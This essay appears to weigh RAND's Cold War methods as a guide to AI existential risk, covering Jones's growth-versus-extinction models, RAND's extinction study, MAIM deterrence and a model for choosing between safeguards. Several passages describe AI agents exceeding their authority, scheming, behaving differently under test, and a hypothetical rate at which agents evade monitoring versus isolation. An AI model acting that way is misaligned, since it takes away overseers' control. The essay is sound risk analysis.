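Writers on AI seem to imply this argument more often than they make it outright. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, came close to making it in an interview, *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023). Asked how RAND was continuing its Cold War tradition of inventing methods, he pointed to its work on decisions under deep uncertainty, which looks for choices that do well when nobody can produce precise probabilities. This approach is a modern version of Hitch's search for robust rankings. For AI, Matheny suggested safety testing, safety research, better laboratory security and caution about open-sourcing, since a developer who releases a system's code cannot take it back after finding a flaw. But he did not claim that RAND's nuclear studies prove such methods will work for AI, nor did he compare the costs of his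 suggestions.

Others doubt how much the nuclear cases apply to AI. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* finds only "partial utility" in comparing AI with nuclear weapons, though it expects strategists to learn from a careful reading of Cold War writing on stability. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, from the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, goes further and argues that "number crunching would do little" to prove or disprove that an AI could take control, because people's conclusions depend on which scenarios they find plausible.

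The precedent is also narrow, because the study of bomber bases assumed a nuclear war and compared ways of being ready for one. It did not estimate the chance of war. Much of the public debate about AI is about the chance of catastrophe, which insiders call p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates ranging from 99.99 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control, so two people who give the same number may disagree about what will happen.

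Matheny pointed out that averaging many people's forecasts improves predictions of ordinary political events. Giving more weight to people with accurate records improves them a little more, but nobody has such a record for human extinction. RAND's success with bomber bases therefore supports using formal analysis to compare safeguards against AI disasters, but it gives little reason to trust anyone's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe.

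### What evaluators can measure

RAND's analysts took blast effects and aircraft ranges from tests, and distances from maps. The closest equivalent for AI is a capability evaluation, in which researchers give a system tasks such as writing software or finding security flaws and record how many it completes. By late 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators regularly ran these tests. They also had records of incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had exceeded the authority people gave them.

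These are real measurements, but test scores are harder to interpret than blast effects. An AI system, unlike a bomb, might behave differently when it is being tested. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that developers have already observed a capacity for scheming and deception. There is also no established way to estimate damage from a score. An analyst could calculate a missile's chance of destroying a parked bomber from its CEP and lethal distance, but nobody can calculate how much the chance of a catastrophe rises when a system completes 90 percent of its tasks instead of 80 percent.

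Incident records have a similar gap. Suppose agents exceed their authority in 10,000 incidents a year, and none has caused a catastrophe. If each incident has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming a catastrophe, the risk of a catastrophe in the next year is 0.1 percent. But by the method used for weapon accidents, a clean record of 10,000 incidents cannot rule out a chance as high as 3 in 10,000 per incident, which would make that risk about 95 percent. The record also covers only the systems in use at the time, so it would be weak evidence about a more capable successor, just as the safe handling of older bombs was weak evidence about sealed-pit weapons.

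The comparison with RAND is less one-sided on rivals, because RAND's figures for Soviet missiles were far too high. But satellites eventually corrected them, and in 1949 aircraft carrying paper filters had collected radioactive particles that revealed the first Soviet atomic test. The Modern War Institute essay argues that a government would have no such instrument for recognizing that a rival had built superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field. The Air Force also controlled the bombers that RAND wanted it to protect, whereas private companies do much of the work on AI, and some release their systems openly.

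### Jones's trade-off between growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones has tried to calculate how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but brings a chance δ of human extinction in each year of use. Jones found that people should keep using it until

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = g/δ

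In the United States, people value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so the left side starts at about 6. If g is 10 percent and δ is 1 percent, the right side is 10. People should therefore use AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 times their annual consumption, and then stop.

How long this takes depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which describes how quickly additional consumption loses value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much. In slides, Jones (2025) gives the intuition that "we do not need a 4th flat screen TV".

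In Jones's model, if γ is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold and carry a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 percent. The result is just as sensitive to the annual risk, δ. With γ at 1, raising δ from 1 to 1.5 percent cuts the 40 years to about 7, and at 2 percent people should not use AI at all. Jones calls his figures of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up".

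Jones's other model avoids this problem because it doesn't require an estimate of the risk. In it, AI carries a one-time chance of killing everyone, and he calculated the largest chance worth accepting.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
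| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Even unlimited consumption justifies little risk when γ is 2. If a year of life at today's American consumption is worth 6 units, no amount of wealth can make it worth more than 7. A gamble that offers 7 instead of 6 is worth taking only if the chance of death is below one in seven, or 14 percent. Ordinary economic growth would gradually deliver part of that gain without AI, so the cutoff falls by half, to about 7 percent.

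The acceptable existential risk is higher if AI also lengthens lives, because extra years do not lose value the way extra consumption does, and dying from AI is no worse for the person who dies than dying from cancer. Jones assumed that AI might cut the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. With γ at 2, this raises the cutoff for acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent.

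### Does the ranking hold?

Jones's choice between using AI and giving it up changes much more easily with the assumptions than R-266's ranking of base systems does. With a 10 percent risk of extinction and 10 percent growth from AI, people should use AI if γ is close to 1. They should give it up if γ is 2, but not if AI also halves the death rate. All six cases in the two growth columns favor using AI if the risk is below 1.9 percent and giving it up if the risk is above 57 percent. Vermeer writes that forecasters often put the risk of extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent, a range in which the answer changes with the assumptions.

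Placing more weight on future generations can lower or raise the cutoff, depending on how AI affects the death rate. With unlimited consumption and γ at 2, Jones found that the added weight lowers the cutoff from 7 to 3 percent if AI has no effect on the death rate, because there is more to lose. If AI halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent, because many more people would enjoy the longer lives.

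More research might improve estimates of AI's effect on medicine, but γ is partly a value judgment, like the choice of criterion in RAND's studies. Economists can estimate it from how people trade money against ordinary risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which presents another model of growth and extinction, cautions that this approach uses an individual's preferences about consumption to measure humanity's willingness to accept extinction. It adds that the people who decide whether to deploy AI may be unusually willing to take risks.

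The acceptable risk also depends on whose consumption the analyst considers, so a government would have to decide whose to use. By Jones's first formula with γ at 2, an average American should accept an annual risk of up to about 1.7 percent in return for 10 percent growth, while someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4 percent.

Like the 1950 bomber study, the model leaves out some of the best options. Jones acknowledges that spending on safety might reduce the risk and that waiting might be better. A forum post extending Jones's *The AI Dilemma* examines whether to pause first. In August 2025 its author reported a coding error that had affected the results on pauses. With the corrected code, pausing was best in some cases. Anyone could check the calculation because it was explicit, which is an advantage over a bare p(doom).

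Jones's work is still useful. He ran the sensitivity tests RAND's analysts recommended, and they show that the answer depends heavily on whether AI would save lives as well as make people richer. He said plainly that he was not trying to settle whether to shut AI down, and the tests do not support using any one of the cutoffs as a safety standard.

### How much to spend

Jones later asked how much to spend on reducing the risk, a question he admitted had first seemed "too open-ended" for standard economics, according to DT Next. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), he compares the risk with the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person. Spread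 over 20 years, this is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5 percent of GDP. His fuller model justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year in most of the cases he considered, even if future generations are given no weight.

The claim that reducing AI risk merits at least 1 percent of GDP is more modest and more robust than a conclusion about whether to develop AI. Spending 1 percent of GDP for 20 years would cost about $20,000 per person. Ignoring interest, that is worthwhile if it lowers each person's chance of death by 0.2 percentage points, for example from 2 percent to 1.8 percent. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely could therefore accept the claim.

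The best amount to spend on reducing AI risk is much less certain. Klement reports in *Preventing the Terminator Scenario* that it is 8.3 percent of GDP a year if the risk is half that in Jones's main case, 5.9 percent if spending removes a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5 percent if future generations count. All three figures are large, but the highest is five times the lowest. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones told Stanford's business school he could not give the exact number.

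The weakest input to Jones's model is the share of the risk that safety spending would remove. Jones had to assume it, whereas RAND could calculate how much protection a bomber shelter would give. His model can justify a budget for AI safety, but it cannot show which projects to fund or whether any of them would work. A later economics paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), studies how fast to develop AI when the productivity of safety work is uncertain.

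### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study that Vermeer had proposed. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They did not try to calculate a probability, and they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

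The team examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. It found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer argues that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone because people are too numerous and dispersed. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. He expects that fires in the most fuel-dense places would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

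Disease looked more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could revive the species. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill 99.99995 percent. The team thought that several pathogens together could probably kill nearly everyone they reached, but an AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that they could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

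The third route came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the weight of the plastic people produce each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers called this a "true extinction threat" but were unsure how an AI would help bring it about.

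RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep operating after its human maintainers had died.

The study shares some strengths with RAND's better Cold War work. Its steps are explicit, and several of its inputs, such as the number of warheads and the warming effect of the gases, come from outside the debate about AI. It also identifies weaknesses that governments can fix without agreeing on p(doom). Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the gases and improving pandemic surveillance, all of which would also help against human attackers. But he gives no costs, so a government with a limited budget could not use the study to decide which to do first.

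### The routes nobody listed

The Existential Risk Observatory objected that nothing would limit an advanced AI to the three routes RAND had examined. Examining known routes can show that a danger exists, but not that the total danger is small. If each of RAND's routes had a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction, and routes nobody has thought of had a combined chance of 2 percent, the total would be about 2.3 percent. Blocking all three known routes would remove only about an eighth of that, and studying them further would not reveal the other 2 percent. Nuclear analysis had a gap of this kind, since nobody modeled the effect of smoke on sunlight until 1982.

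A commenter on the Observatory's post replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for a concrete example of another strategy. The request was fair because if critics can always appeal to an unspecified route, no study could lower anyone's estimate of the risk. RAND's four requirements are a better answer to that appeal than its list of routes, since an AI that could not affect the physical world or survive without people would fail by many methods, including ones nobody has imagined.

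The claim that extinction requires intent is less secure. The team found that extinction by any of its three routes was implausible unless someone was seeking it, but an unknown route might not require intent. Jones, for example, imagines a superintelligence that wipes out humanity without malice.

The Observatory also thought RAND had chosen the wrong criterion. RAND asked how hard it would be to kill everyone, which reveals little about how hard it would be to take control. Conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, or 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could later cause extinction by any method. The analogy is loose, because the Dutch also faced an invading army, but the point about the criterion is sound.

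Vermeer goes beyond the study when he writes that shutting down AI development makes sense "only if people don't care much about the benefits". Jones's model contradicts this when γ is 3 and the death rate does not improve, because people who would welcome unlimited wealth should still refuse a 3 percent risk of extinction to get it.

RAND has since tried other approaches. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to an AI crisis. An exercise can reveal that officials have no plan, but its designers can also determine the result in advance, as RAND's analysts complained about the government's war games in 1956. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

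### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers have borrowed the theory of nuclear deterrence but not its methods of calculation. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Rivals would sabotage any country's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, and the expectation of sabotage would deter countries from trying. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, describes this as "roughly akin" to mutually assured destruction. The argument for MAIM rests on the analogy and on general strategic reasoning, with no calculation like those RAND made in its study of bomber bases.

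A simple model shows what such a calculation would need. Let d be the chance that rivals detect a project in time, and s the chance that their sabotage then succeeds. Nobody has good estimates of either. The project survives with probability 1 − ds. If a government would gain as much from success as it would lose from sabotage, it should go ahead whenever ds is below one half. Deterring it therefore requires ds to be at least one half, for example with d and s both at about 71 percent. If the government would lose only a quarter as much from sabotage as it would gain from success, ds must be at least 80 percent, for example with both at about 89 percent.

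Detection is a particular problem for MAIM. A country that retaliates after a nuclear attack knows the attack has happened, but a country that sabotages a rival's AI project has to act before the project is finished, when the evidence may be ambiguous. In this respect, MAIM looks more like Curtis LeMay's plan to strike first than like a second strike, and RAND's objection to that plan applies here too. A mistaken cyberattack on a data center would be far less terrible than a mistaken nuclear strike, but the other government might respond with something worse than a cyberattack.

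*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), by RAND researchers, assesses the proposal. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests relying on mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. His alternative also depends on guesses about how governments will behave, but a country that makes itself more resilient benefits somewhat whatever its rivals do.

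### Can a model choose between safeguards?

R-266 helped the Air Force choose among four base systems by comparing their costs. Neither Jones's papers nor RAND's extinction study compares AI safeguards in this way. An optimist about modeling could reply that these studies addressed the wrong kind of question, and that models would be more useful for choosing between particular safeguards.

Suppose a company can afford only one of two protections for its AI agents. Monitoring software looks for unauthorized actions and stops them, while isolation cuts the agents off from most outside systems. Some unauthorized actions are mistakes, but in others the agent tries to get around the safeguard.

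| Unauthorized actions that get through | Simple mistakes | Active evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1% | 80% |
| Isolation | 10% | 15% |

If x is the share of dangerous actions that involve evasion, monitoring fails in 0.01(1 − x) + 0.8x of cases and isolation in 0.1(1 − x) + 0.15x. The two failure rates are equal when x is about 12 percent. If every reasonable estimate of x lies between 20 and 60 percent, isolation is better, and the company can choose it without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. If estimates run from 5 to 30 percent, the company should try to learn more about evasion or look for a third option.

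The company could measure most of these figures. It could count how many mistakes each safeguard stops, and pay people to train or instruct agents to evade the safeguards, which is a form of the red teaming that Matheny recommends. The nuclear precedent best supports modeling in this case, because the analyst would be comparing specific alternatives with partly measured inputs, as Wohlstetter's team did.

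The 15 percent figure comes from systems available for testing, and a much more capable system might find a way out of isolation that no tester had thought of. RAND's analysts also had to plan for weapons that did not exist yet, but they could calculate what a better missile would do to a shelter. Nobody has a comparable formula for how a safeguard's failure rate changes as AI systems improve. Measurements on current systems could therefore justify isolating the agents a company uses now, but the company would have to repeat them for each new system. The same measurements would be much weaker evidence that isolation could contain a superintelligence.
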